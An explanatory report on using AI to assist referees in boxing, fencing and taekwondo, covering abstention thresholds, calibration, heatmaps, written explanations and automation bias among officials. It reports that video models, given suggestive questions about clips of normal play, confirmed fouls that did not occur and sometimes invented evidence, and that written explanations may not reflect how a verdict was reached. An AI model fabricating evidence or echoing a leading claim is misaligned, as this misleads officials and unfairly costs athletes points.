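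Boxing could also reduce the influence of a biased judge without AI. Baumann and Singleton (2024), in *They were robbed! Scoring by the middlemost*, propose that a majority of the judges should decide each round, and that the boxer with more rounds should win. At present, a partisan judge who wants to look honest can give any seven of the twelve rounds to the boxer they favour. Under the proposal, each of those rounds would count only if another judge also gave it to that boxer, and the partisan judge can't know in advance which rounds those will be. Majority scores for each round would also be better training data than one judge's card.

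### Fencing: separating what happened from who had priority

Foil suits AI support better than boxing does because its convention depends on the order of actions. If software could list each fencer's actions and when they began, a short set of rules could in principle decide who had right of way. *FERA* takes this approach by separating the recognition of movements from the decision about the point.

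The footage comes from three Grand Prix competitions with about 130 fencers. The software tracks 12 joints on each fencer. It also flips one copy of the video so that the fencer it is analysing always appears on the left, which means it doesn't have to learn every action twice. For each frame it calculates 101 numbers, including joint positions, angles and speeds. A neural network uses these to recognise 11 actions, such as a lunge, a parry or a beat (a sharp tap on the opponent's blade), and five blade positions.

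The network infers the blade's position from the arm and body rather than tracking the blade itself, because foils move too fast for 25 frames per second and often blur or vanish. That is a serious handicap in a sport where a small contact between blades can transfer the right of way.

People found the blade actions difficult too. A competitive foil fencer labelled the clips, and a second annotator reviewed 1,103 segments, each a short stretch of one fencer's movement. They disagreed about 81 segments (7.3%) and, after discussion, relabelled 75 and removed six. Most of the disagreements concerned beats, parries and waiting, and few concerned steps or lunges. Because the second annotator was reviewing existing labels, two people working independently would probably have disagreed more often.

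FERA's final step uses the recognised actions and the scoring lights to choose between left, right and none. In the tested version, a random forest trained on past decisions makes this choice, rather than a written priority rule. FERA therefore shares boxing's problem of learning from officials who may be inconsistent. The text of the rules is used only when a language model writes an explanation.

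The random forest got 62.4% of 484 exchanges right. Always guessing the same side would have got about 47% if left and right were equally common. The model found only 13 of the 25 exchanges in which neither fencer scored. According to the paper, this isn't good enough for an autonomous referee. Anyone considering such a system would learn more from its accuracy when both coloured lights come on, because nobody needs to decide priority if only one fencer hits.

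The random forest seems not to have been applying the convention. Information about which action came first contributed little or nothing to its decisions, even though the order of actions is central to right of way. The timing data may have been too imprecise to use. On average, the software placed the start of an action 3.7 frames (about 0.15 seconds) away from where the annotators had put it. If one fencer begins to attack a tenth of a second before the other, an error of that size can reverse the order.

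Separating the two steps is still a good idea because it makes problems like this possible to find. A referee can read that the software recorded a lunge on the left and no parry on the right, and can see whether it misidentified the actions or drew the wrong conclusion from them. If the federation changes how referees interpret an attack, developers can update the final step without retraining the movement recognition.

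Developers can also test each step separately, which helps them see whether a gain in one step improves the final decision. Adding depth estimates made FERA better at recognising actions, but the accuracy of its final decisions barely changed, and the number of "none" exchanges it found fell from 13 to seven.

### General video models and leading questions

General-purpose video models process a clip and answer a question about it in one step, without producing a separate list of actions that an official could check. The best ones scored about 60% on *RefereeBench*, the multi-sport test by Xu and colleagues, although companies have released stronger models since.

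Doubao-Seed-1.8, the top model, correctly identified whether there was a foul in 92.5% of cases but chose the right reasons for fouls and penalties only about half the time. The 92.5% is less impressive than it looks because the clips in the main test came from officiating incidents, so a model that usually answered "yes" would do well. Knowledge of the rules was a weakness even without video. Gemini 3 Flash, another leading model, correctly answered 69.3% of 2,684 written questions from referee exams.

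Adding sound raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the video questions from 60.6% to 76.5%. Some of the gain may come from real evidence in the audio, but Xu and colleagues found the clips by searching the commentary for words such as "foul" and "penalty", so the model may be repeating a ruling it picked up from the commentary. A combat sports federation should remove the commentary and any view of the referee's signal before it tests a model.

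Xu and colleagues also showed two models 20 clips of normal play from each sport, none containing a foul. Every question offered an answer such as "no foul" or "no penalty". They asked some questions twice, first with neutral wording and then with suggestive wording. The table shows how often the models still reported an offence or a penalty.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
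| Was there a foul? | 37.7% | 12.7% |
| Which foul was it? (neutral wording) | 63.6% | 41.6% |
| Which foul was it? (suggestive wording) | 76.8% | 60.4% |
| What was the penalty? (neutral wording) | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| What was the penalty? (suggestive wording) | 76.8% | 74.9% |

Gemini sometimes invented evidence, such as a referee's penalty signal after a normal body check. The wording of the question matters in combat sports because a coach's challenge is already leading: a coach who asks for a penalty is claiming that the opponent fell or stepped over the line. If an operator passes that claim to the model, it may be more likely to confirm it. It would be safer to ask what each athlete did, without mentioning who made the challenge or what they wanted.

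## When the model should withhold a verdict

When a model is unsure about a kick, it can abstain, leaving the verdict to an official. Developers usually set a threshold for this, so that the model abstains whenever its confidence score is below, for example, 0.9. A higher threshold sends more cases to officials and should leave fewer mistakes among the verdicts the model still gives, so the choice of threshold depends on how many extra reviews a federation will accept to avoid one wrong point.

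### What a stricter threshold does

Coverage is the share of cases in which the model gives a verdict. The error among accepted cases is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a model judges 200 kicks:

| Confidence score | Kicks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.95 | 100 | 3 |
| About 0.85 | 60 | 9 |
| About 0.65 | 40 | 16 |

With no threshold, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 14% (28 in 200). A threshold of 0.8 lowers coverage to 80% and the error rate to 7.5% (12 in 160). A threshold of 0.9 lowers coverage to 50% and the error rate to 3%.

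The stricter threshold isn't always better, because officials also make mistakes on the kicks the model leaves to them. If they are wrong on 10% of these kicks, the total number of wrong rulings is 16 with a threshold of 0.8 and 13 with 0.9. If they are wrong on 20%, the total is 20 with 0.8 and 23 with 0.9, so the stricter threshold is worse. The withheld kicks are probably harder than average, so officials may be wrong about them more often than usual.

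*FERA*, a refereeing system for foil fencing, got 62.4% of exchanges right when it ruled on all of them. With the threshold for ruling set at 0.55, it ruled on 62.4% of exchanges (the same number by coincidence) and got 66.2% of those right. At 0.65, it ruled on only 22.7% and got 71.8% of those right. At the higher threshold, a referee would have to decide more than three quarters of the exchanges, and the system would still get more than a quarter of the rest wrong.

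### Whether 90% confidence means right 90% of the time

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. In the invented example, the kicks with a score of 0.95 were right 97% of the time, those with 0.85 were right 85% of the time, and those with 0.65 were right 60% of the time. The gaps are 2, 0 and 5 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its share of the kicks gives the expected calibration error:

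0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 percentage points

For comparison, the version of FERA's movement recognition that fed its final decisions had an error of about 11 points.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a paper on answering questions about video and sound, describes a model that gives every answer the same confidence. If that score is 80% and the model is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. FERA's confidence scores for its final decisions come fairly close to this. They were reasonable but didn't vary enough to be of much use. Based on the published percentages, FERA was right about 63% of the time when its confidence was between 0.55 and 0.65, and 56% of the time when it was below 0.55.

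If a model is calibrated, its threshold also implies how much worse a wrong point is than a review. Suppose officials always get a review right. The model should then rule only if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm of a wrong point, is less than the harm of a review. A threshold of 0.90 treats one wrong point as being as bad as ten reviews, a threshold of 0.70 as bad as about three, and a threshold of 0.99 as bad as a hundred. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

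### A hidden foot and a rare kick

A model can be uncertain because the evidence is poor (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it hasn't learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). If an arm hides the foot, the video may not contain the answer, and training on more kicks won't supply it, though another camera might. If an athlete performs a rare spinning kick in full view, the model may have seen few examples, so more training data would help.

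Hidden joints reduce accuracy. *Action Recognition in Real-World Ambient Assisted Living Environment* (2025) randomly hid parts of the skeleton data and found that methods not designed for this got much worse as more was hidden. But the model will withhold a verdict only if its confidence falls too.

Ortiz tested this on 300 questions about everyday videos with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google. With up to 18 frames per video, withholding answers below a confidence threshold of 0.71 reduced the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, and the model still answered 63.7% of the questions. When Ortiz gave the model only six frames, its median confidence stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not show when it lacks the information to answer.

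That conclusion seems too strong for this part of the test. The model's confidence should match its chance of being right, and losing two thirds of the frames raised the overall error only to 27.4%. At the same threshold, coverage fell to 53.7% and the error among accepted cases stayed at about 9%, so the threshold still worked.

Ortiz got a more worrying result by giving the model frames from only the first half of each video. Its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability it gave its chosen answer fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%. The model's overconfidence therefore almost doubled, from about 5 percentage points to 9. Something similar could happen in taekwondo if the frames leave out the moment of contact.

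Ortiz suggests capping confidence at what the available evidence can support, but hasn't built such a system. A federation could use a crude version now by having the model withhold any verdict on contact unless two cameras show both the foot and the headgear at the critical moment. This rule would work even if missing evidence didn't affect the confidence score.

Giving a general-purpose model an option such as "can't tell" isn't enough to make it withhold a verdict when it should. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) added a similar option to 129 questions about characters in long videos. One model never chose it and another chose it 3.1% of the time. A third chose it for 11.6% of the questions but still got half of the rest wrong. In Xu and colleagues' refereeing test, the question about fouls also had a "not sure" option, but Gemini 3 Flash still reported fouls in more than a third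 of the clips of normal play.

### Running the model several times

Developers can estimate the model's uncertainty by running it several times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. They normally use dropout only in training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on a few units. If they leave it on afterwards, the same kick produces a slightly different answer in each run. Answers that vary a lot suggest that the model hasn't learned this kind of kick well.

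In an example from Shariatmadar and colleagues, three runs of FST.ai 2.0 assign probabilities of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.50 to the leading technique. The mean is 0.583 and the variance is about 0.0039 (the paper prints 0.0036), so the runs typically differ from the mean by about six percentage points. The system can send a kick to the jury if confidence is too low or the variance is too high.

It can also replace the single probability with an interval from the lowest plausible value to the highest. Here the interval is 0.50 to 0.65, the range of the three runs. The paper calls this a conservative estimate, but a fourth run would have an even chance of falling outside the range. It would take 39 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

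More runs wouldn't solve every problem, because they all use the same video. If a foot passes in front of the head without touching it, every run may classify it as contact, and the interval would then be narrow but wrong.

Dropout has done only moderately well in other tests. *Knowing When to Answer* found that it can improve calibration, but that it takes extra computing time and doesn't always rank the riskiest answers correctly. *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026), a study of exercise recognition in real gyms, recommends two other measures as faster and more reliable. One is an energy score, which uses the network's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. The other is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new movement lies from the training examples, allowing for how much those examples vary. Either could help detect a rare kick,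 but the study warns that a model can be good at detecting unfamiliar movements overall and still be overconfident when it makes mistakes.

### FST.ai's rule for awarding a point

Shariatmadar and colleagues propose an interval-based rule for the next generation of the protector and scoring system (PSS). Pressure sensors, motion sensors and the speed of the foot on video each give a value between 0 and 1, with a range for measurement error. The software combines these values into an impact score, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. A separate classifier estimates the probability that the hit was valid.

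The system awards the point automatically only if the lowest plausible impact is at least 65 and the lowest plausible probability is at least 0.70. The threshold of 65 is an example, as the real one would vary with weight, gender and age. The paper works through two kicks:

| | First kick | Second kick |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.78–0.86 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Impact from motion sensors | 0.60–0.70 | 0.55–0.63 |
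| Foot speed | 0.50–0.58 | 0.48–0.54 |
| Combined impact | 67.0–75.6 | 62.1–69.7 |
| Lowest plausible probability | 0.721 | About 0.71 |
| Result | Automatic point | Human review |

For the first kick, the lowest impact is

100 × (0.5 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50) = 67.0

The classifier's raw score for this kick is at least 0.95, which converts to a probability of at least 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁹⁵) ≈ 0.721. Both values pass, so the kick scores. The second kick fails because its value of 62.1 is below the minimum of 65, so the system sends an official the clip, the sensor readings and the reason it failed.

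The rule matters for the second kick because a system that used only its best estimate would have passed it on impact, since the middle of its impact range is 65.9. Using the interval protects the opponent from losing points because of a badly calibrated sensor.

However, the rule as written sends every kick that fails either condition to review. An official would have to review a weak kick with a plausible impact of 40 to 50, even though it couldn't have reached 65. Ten unnecessary reviews would take almost eight minutes even at 47 seconds each, the quickest time at Paris, while three full rounds last only six minutes. It would be better to reject a kick automatically if its highest plausible impact is below 65, and to review only those whose range includes 65.

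The width of the range also depends on the equipment. A worn sensor with a wider range would send more kicks to review than a new one, so the same kick could score at once against one opponent and need a review against another. A federation should set a maximum width and replace equipment whose range exceeds it.

The probability threshold seems too low for an automatic point. In the same paper, the referee's display shows confidence above 0.9 in green, 0.7 to 0.9 in yellow (moderate) and below 0.7 in red (uncertain). The first kick's probability range is 0.721 to 0.760, so it would score automatically even though the display would mark it yellow. If those probabilities are well calibrated, 24 to 28 of every 100 such points would be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would match the display's cutoff for green and send this kick to an official.

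The developers also report that ambiguous light kicks in their pilot had a mean uncertainty score of 0.18. If this is the variance of a yes-or-no answer, p × (1 − p), it corresponds to a probability of about 0.76. Many ambiguous kicks could then pass the 0.70 condition, leaving the impact score as the only safeguard.

### The proposal to decide automatically above 90%

*Faster, more accurate?*, the study that re-judged the Paris reviews, suggests a simpler rule in which the AI decides alone if its confidence is above 90% and a human is called in if it is lower. But the study gives no confidence scores for the nine clips on which the model and the jury disagreed, so it can't show that the rule would have sent any of them to a human.

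A 90% confidence threshold is also less strict than it sounds. The model's verdicts matched the jury's on 94.9% of the test clips. If its confidence were well calibrated against the jury's rulings, the average would be about 95%. A clip at 91% would then be one of the more doubtful ones, but the model would still give a verdict on it.

The researchers cite Ma and Kabala's *Refereeing the Sport of Squash with a Machine Learning System* (2024) for the proposal, and that study contains a good example of the danger. Ma and Kabala trained neural networks on 400 referee decisions and reached about 85% accuracy. In one case the referee had the rally replayed, but the network gave a 94% probability to awarding the point to one of the players. Ma and Kabala comment that this was a close call and that the probability shouldn't have been above 90%, yet under the proposed rule nobody would have reviewed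 the ruling.

The exact wording of a threshold matters with a chatbot, because a chatbot asked for its confidence tends to give round numbers. In Ortiz's main test, 189 answers had a confidence of 0.9 or more, but only 52 remained at a threshold of 0.92. Most of the others were probably at exactly 0.9. A rule that accepts "90% or more" could therefore cover 63% of the questions, while "more than 90%" could cover as few as 17%. The error rate among accepted answers was 9% for the larger group and about 2% for the smaller one.

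### What to measure before choosing a threshold

A federation can't take its threshold from published research. *Beyond Binary Contrast* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to calibration in self-supervised action recognition, where models learn from unlabelled movements. The tests of confidence described here mostly used other sports or everyday videos.

A trial in shadow mode, with rulings from independent referees, can supply the data for setting a threshold, as long as the software also saves its scores for cases in which it would have withheld a verdict. The most useful result is a graph showing, for each possible threshold, the share of cases the software would rule on and its error rate on those cases. *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* also recommends this graph. The federation needs separate graphs for contact, turns and boundary calls,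 because a threshold that works for a foot on the line may be far too low for a turn.

Calibration matters most close to the threshold. If the federation is considering a threshold of 0.95, it should check how often verdicts with scores between 0.95 and 0.97 are right. An average over all scores could hide a problem in that range because it would include thousands of kicks that are easy to judge.

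A strict threshold also means that testing requires more cases. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted cases is below 1%, the federation needs about 300 accepted cases without a mistake. At 22.7% coverage, which FERA had at its stricter threshold, this would take more than 1,300 cases of that type.

The two kinds of uncertainty need separate tests. The federation could test uncertainty from poor evidence by rerunning the same clips with one camera's footage removed, fewer frames or the ankle hidden, and checking whether the model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy. The developers could test uncertainty from gaps in training by leaving one kind of kick out of the training data and checking whether the finished model abstains when shown that kick.

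The federation should choose the threshold on one set of events and check it on another. FERA's developers tuned separate thresholds for recognising each movement in each part of their data. When they replaced these with a shared set of averages, the accuracy of the final decisions fell from 62.4% to 58.7%. A new arena may also require more training. *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* found that a few hundred local examples considerably improved calibration.

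Finally, the federation should measure how accurately officials judge the kicks on which the model withholds a verdict, and how long those reviews take. If the officials do no better than the model on kicks just below the threshold, lowering it would save time without adding mistakes. If they do much better on kicks just above it, the threshold should be higher.

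## Showing the model's reasons to officials

If a model suggests only a score, the official has nothing to check. A good explanation points to the evidence behind the suggestion, so the official knows where to look first. Officials find a wrong suggestion more convincing when it comes with a bad explanation.

| What the official sees | What it helps to check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selected frames and camera angles | Whether the foot reached the headgear | Whether a better frame or angle exists |
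| Skeleton and path of the foot | Whether the software followed the right leg | Whether the foot touched anything |
| Heatmap | Which parts of the picture raised the model's score | Whether contact occurred |
| Measured values beside thresholds | Which condition failed, and by how much | Whether the measurement was right |
| Written reason citing a rule | Which rule the software connects with the action | Whether this reason produced the verdict |
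| Similar past cases | How other officials ruled | Whether those rulings were right |

### Frames, skeletons and arrows

Selected frames are the best explanation when the question is whether contact occurred, because they contain the evidence. The main risk is that they leave out the angle the officials need. *Improving the approval of jumping techniques on the balance beam* notes that gymnastics usually reviews video from a fixed side camera, which can leave parts of the athlete's body out of sight. A taekwondo jury should therefore be able to switch to any of the other camera angles.

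Replay speed also matters. Football's protocol for video assistant referees (VAR) uses slow motion to find the point of contact and normal speed to judge intensity and intent. The study *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced* examined whether officials can set aside what they have just seen in slow motion. It showed 80 elite English officials 60 incidents, each twice, and varied the order of the two speeds. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) reports a related experiment with 88 elite referees from five countries.

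Taekwondo has a similar division. Slow motion helps an official check whether a toe touched the headgear, but an official judging whether a kick landed hard or made an athlete stagger should see it at normal speed, since a frozen frame doesn't help with that decision.

FST.ai draws graphics over the replay. According to Shariatmadar and colleagues, it highlights the ankle, knee and hip if their movement fits a scoring kick, and adds arrows for the path and acceleration of the foot. An official can then quickly see if the software has followed the wrong leg. However, highlighting the joints only for a scoring kick reveals the software's verdict. A neutral overlay would mark the same joints in every clip.

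Officials also need a way to switch the overlay off, because a dot on the foot can cover the few centimetres that matter. If the software has estimated the position of a hidden ankle, it should mark that point differently, perhaps with a hollow dot.

### What a heatmap can and can't show

FST.ai produces heatmaps with a method called Grad-CAM, which works on neural networks that process images. Such a network turns a frame into a stack of small grids known as feature maps. Each map has high values where the network has found a particular pattern. Grad-CAM then takes three steps:

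1. For each map, it calculates how much the score for a verdict such as "head kick" would change if the values in the map rose slightly. The average over the map is the map's weight, α.
2. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results.
3. It replaces negative values with zero and stretches the grid over the frame.

In symbols, where Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and ReLU is the function that removes negative values:

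heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Suppose one map responds to a raised foot and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to a forearm in front of the face and has a weight of −0.3. In a cell where the foot map is 0.8 and the forearm map is 0.2, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34, so the cell is highlighted. In a cell where the foot map is 0.2 and the forearm map is 0.9, the result is −0.17, which becomes zero.

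The forearm lowered the model's score, but the heatmap doesn't show this to the official. This is a serious drawback for blocked kicks, where the official needs to notice the arm. A second heatmap for the verdict "no contact" could help.

A bright patch on the head in a heatmap means only that this part of the picture raised the model's score. The patch could look the same if the foot had passed five centimetres in front of the face. Heatmaps are also coarse. If the last feature map has 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers about 274 by 154 pixels of a 1080p frame. A helmet 100 pixels wide would fit inside one cell, together with the foot and the gap between them.

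It is easy to read too much into a heatmap. Shariatmadar and colleagues give this example for a possible head kick:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bottom | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

They write that it clearly highlights the top centre and the middle, where the opponent's head and the kicker's leg are. The centre cell does have the highest value, but the top centre has only 0.2, which is lower than the values of two cells on the right. Someone who expects a head kick can still interpret these numbers as showing one.

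An organiser should also ask which network's output the heatmap explains. FST.ai's published technique classifier receives one athlete's joint coordinates and no image. A heatmap over the video would have to come from a different network and would explain that network's output.

When the input is joint coordinates, FST.ai can instead show attention maps, which give a weight for each joint in each frame. A map might show, for example, that the kicking ankle had a large weight between frames 12 and 18. But attention weights describe how the network combined its inputs, and a joint with a large weight doesn't necessarily change the verdict much.

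### Measured values beside their thresholds

Numbers are easier to check. If the software awards extra points when the torso turns by more than 120 degrees, a display reading "turn: 131 degrees, minimum: 120" gives the actual reason for the suggestion. The official can then use the replay to judge whether 131 degrees is plausible. Showing the margin of error would also help, since with a measurement of 131 ± 15 degrees, the true turn could be below the minimum.

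Each condition for awarding a score needs its own confidence value. In an example from Shariatmadar and Osman, FST.ai suggests with 88% confidence that a turning head kick should score five points, and the jury rejects the score because there wasn't enough contact. The 88% may have referred mainly to the technique, which the jury didn't dispute. Separate values for technique, turn and contact would have shown the jury which part was doubtful.

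In another example, a jury member sees a suggested score with 89% confidence, uses the overlay to verify that the kick landed above the shoulder, and confirms the score within three seconds. But a kick can reach the right height without touching the head. The display should direct the official to the question that decides the points, which here is whether the kick touched the head.

### Written reasons

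A language model can turn the software's output into a sentence and cite a rule. *FERA*, the foil fencing system, writes the recognised actions of both fencers as a script and searches a small database for the rules closest in meaning. It then gives the script and the rules to a language model, with a prompt to return a decision and a short justification.

The random forest made the decisions tested in FERA, so the language model that writes the explanations could choose a different fencer. Even if the two agree, the written reason may have nothing to do with how the random forest decided. The language model might write that the left fencer attacked first, although the order of actions contributed little or nothing to the random forest's decisions. A referee who saw on the replay that the left fencer did attack first would then trust the random forest for the wrong reason. FERA's developers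 present the written explanations as a demonstration and haven't measured their quality.

Football has a better test of written reasons. *X-VARS* (Held, Itani and colleagues, 2024) trained a system on more than 22,000 questions and answers about fouls, with explanations from over 70 experienced referees. A video model predicts the foul's type and severity. A language model then receives these predictions, along with information from the video, and writes an answer.

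Twenty referees each rated explanations for 20 short clips, without knowing whether a referee or X-VARS had written them. They considered whether each explanation fitted the video and the laws of the game. On a scale from 1 to 5, explanations written by referees averaged 4.0 and those written by X-VARS averaged 3.8. The raters agreed or strongly agreed with 79% of the explanations written by referees and 76% of those written by X-VARS.

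X-VARS did much worse at getting the ruling right. It matched the reference label for the offence and the card in 62% of cases. Its average accuracy across the four possible outcomes, from no offence to a red card, was only 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of the gap between 62% and 76% may exist because experienced referees often disagree about fouls. But the raters also read each explanation while they judged the clip, so a fluent explanation may have persuaded them. It would have been better if they had ruled on each clip before reading the explanation.

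In X-VARS, the written answer gave the same ruling as the video model's prediction in only 76% of cases. Held and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the language model also uses the video. But if a screen showed the video model's ruling above the language model's reasons, the two would conflict about a quarter of the time. X-VARS also sometimes describes actions that aren't in the video.

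Newer systems may give better explanations. In *SoccerRef-Agents*, Meng, Song and colleagues (2026) divide football refereeing among several AI agents and report better decisions and explanations than general-purpose models produce. A written explanation must also refer to the right moment, but the best model in the refereeing test by Xu and colleagues picked the decisive moment from four options only half the time. Each sentence of an explanation should therefore link to the frames it describes.

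Another approach shows officials precedents instead of reasons. *SoccerNet-FoulRet* (2026) retrieves similar past fouls together with the referees' decisions. This could help taekwondo officials with subjective fouls such as grabbing, which can't be settled by measurement and where consistency matters. However, there is no agreed measure of similarity between fouls, and a search can return several cases that officials got wrong in the same way. A federation could start with a small library of clips that its referee committee has reviewed.

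### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the verdict. Referees' ratings can't establish this, because a false reason may be just as persuasive as a true one. Developers can test it by changing the thing that the explanation mentions and running the model again:

- If FERA's text cites an earlier attack, they can swap the starting times of the two attacks. If the random forest's verdict and confidence stay the same, the order wasn't the reason.
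- If a heatmap highlights the foot, they can blur the foot and, in a second run, an equally large area elsewhere. Blurring the foot should lower the score more.
- If the display gives the angle of the turn as the reason for the extra points, lowering the angle below the threshold should remove those points from the suggestion.

The last test is easy to pass because a fixed rule produces the score. This is a good reason to use such rules wherever possible, even if a neural network supplies the measurements.

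An explanation can accurately describe how the software reached a wrong verdict. If the software reports contact because it misplaced an ankle, an official can notice the error only if the display shows where it placed the ankle. Developers could test this by showing officials staged touches and near misses with the software's explanations. If the heatmaps look the same for both, they won't help officials catch a false report of contact.

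### What FST.ai's trust figures show

FST.ai's developers cite several figures as evidence that officials understand and accept the system. Shariatmadar and colleagues report an 83% overlap between the model's heatmaps and the places where referees focused. In a separate evaluation on 300 match segments, the attention maps agreed with the referees' reasons in 78% of ambiguous cases.

Both numbers measure how much the explanations resemble human ones. They don't show that the explanations are faithful or that they help officials find mistakes. The overlap can also be high just because the model and the referees both focus on the athletes' heads, whatever happens there. The paper doesn't describe how the developers recorded the referees' attention, or give the number of ambiguous cases behind the 78% figure. It would be more useful to report the overlap separately for right and wrong verdicts.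 If it is 83% for both, officials can't use it to tell which verdicts are wrong.

The trust figure comes from a survey of 27 referees, who gave an average rating of 4.65 out of 5. The developers divide this by 5 and present it as "93% trust", which sounds as if 93% of the referees trusted the system. If the scale starts at 1, a referee who didn't trust the system at all would still score 20%. The paper also reports that 87% of referees found the system valuable, but no whole number of referees out of 27 rounds to 87%, so this figure may come from another survey.

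Ideally, officials would trust the system a lot when it is right and very little when it is wrong. An average trust score can't show whether they do.

### Why fewer overrides could be bad news

Shariatmadar and colleagues also report that jury overrides fell from 31% in 2023–2024 to 18% in the pilot, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Juries had no AI suggestions to reject before the pilot, so the 31% presumably refers to overturned referee decisions, while the 18% could refer to rejected suggestions. If the pilot was only a simulation, as parts of the paper suggest, its overrides didn't happen in real matches.

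Even a true fall in overrides would have two possible explanations. Suppose juries look at 100 suggestions and never reject a correct one:

| | Wrong suggestions | Overrides | Wrong suggestions that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Better suggestions | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Less checking | 31 | 18 | 13 |

The override rate is 18% in both of the last two rows, but in the last row 13 athletes have lost or gained points unfairly. The developers also report that variance among jury decisions fell by 35% with the overlays. This doesn't show that the decisions were more accurate either, since officials who all follow the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong.

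English football is a real example of the difficulty. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, studied 1,520 Premier League matches over four seasons. Referees changed their decision in 233 of the 245 cases (95.1%) where the VAR, a human official watching the video, sent them to the monitor to review it. Much of the VAR's advice was probably good, because the VAR is supposed to intervene only over clear errors or serious missed incidents. But referees who always deferred to the VAR would produce a similar figure.

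Walker and colleagues also cite research from the Dutch league, where referees were more likely to reject advice from VARs who were younger, less experienced or lower in rank. Those VARs may have given worse advice, or referees may have been reacting to their status. If status matters, officials may find it particularly hard to reject a system their own federation has introduced as more accurate than they are.

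To tell whether the suggestions have improved or officials are checking them less, a federation needs cases in which it knows the suggestion is wrong. It can then count how many of those the officials reject, and how many correct suggestions they reject by mistake. Officials would see fewer wrong suggestions if the suggestions had improved, but would catch a smaller share of the wrong ones if they were checking less.

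### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Radiologists have taken part in several experiments of this kind. Like a review jury, they look for small details in images, increasingly with advice from software.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, each with a suggested classification. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

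| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions, so part of the difference may come from correct suggestions helping them. The suggestions were also often wrong, in 30% of the last 40 cases. With a more reliable system, people would have fewer errors to miss but might check less.

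In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans from 20 cases both with and without AI. In cases where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI and 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group seems to have had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that the AI's false findings don't influence experts.

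Other experiments suggest that some caution is needed even with experts. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In a pathology study, AI improved overall performance but led people to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Contested calls in taekwondo include many hard cases, so an improvement in average accuracy could hide the same problem.

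The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker when experts did a task that resembled their real work, as they did in all four studies that didn't find it. Referees are experts with a reputation to lose, which should make them less prone to the bias, but they also work under time pressure, in front of coaches and a crowd.

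A federation shouldn't assume that adding heatmaps or written reasons makes a system safer. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), a baseball study, cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. The explanations didn't further improve how well people and AI performed together.

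### A similar experiment for referees

None of these experiments tested taekwondo officials with an AI system, but a federation could run one at a referee seminar. The experiment would need clips with agreed answers. Each official would see some clips without AI, some with a suggestion, and some with a suggestion and an explanation. The organisers should randomly assign clips to these conditions separately for each official, so that no official sees a clip twice but every clip appears in all three conditions across the group.

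The wrong suggestions should be real mistakes the software made in shadow mode, because invented ones might be too easy to spot. Shariatmadar and colleagues propose a training simulator in which referees judge ambiguous clips and compare their answers with those of experts, but the simulator selects clips on which the model had low confidence. Referees also need practice with clips on which the model was confident and wrong, because nothing on the screen will warn them about those mistakes.

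Scoring should separate errors caused by the AI's suggestion from errors officials would make anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, which can include both kinds of error. If 15% of officials wrongly see contact in a clip on their own and 40% do so after a wrong suggestion, the suggestion accounts for 25 of those 40 percentage points. Comparing the second condition with the third would show whether the explanation reduces or increases that effect.

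### What to show, and when

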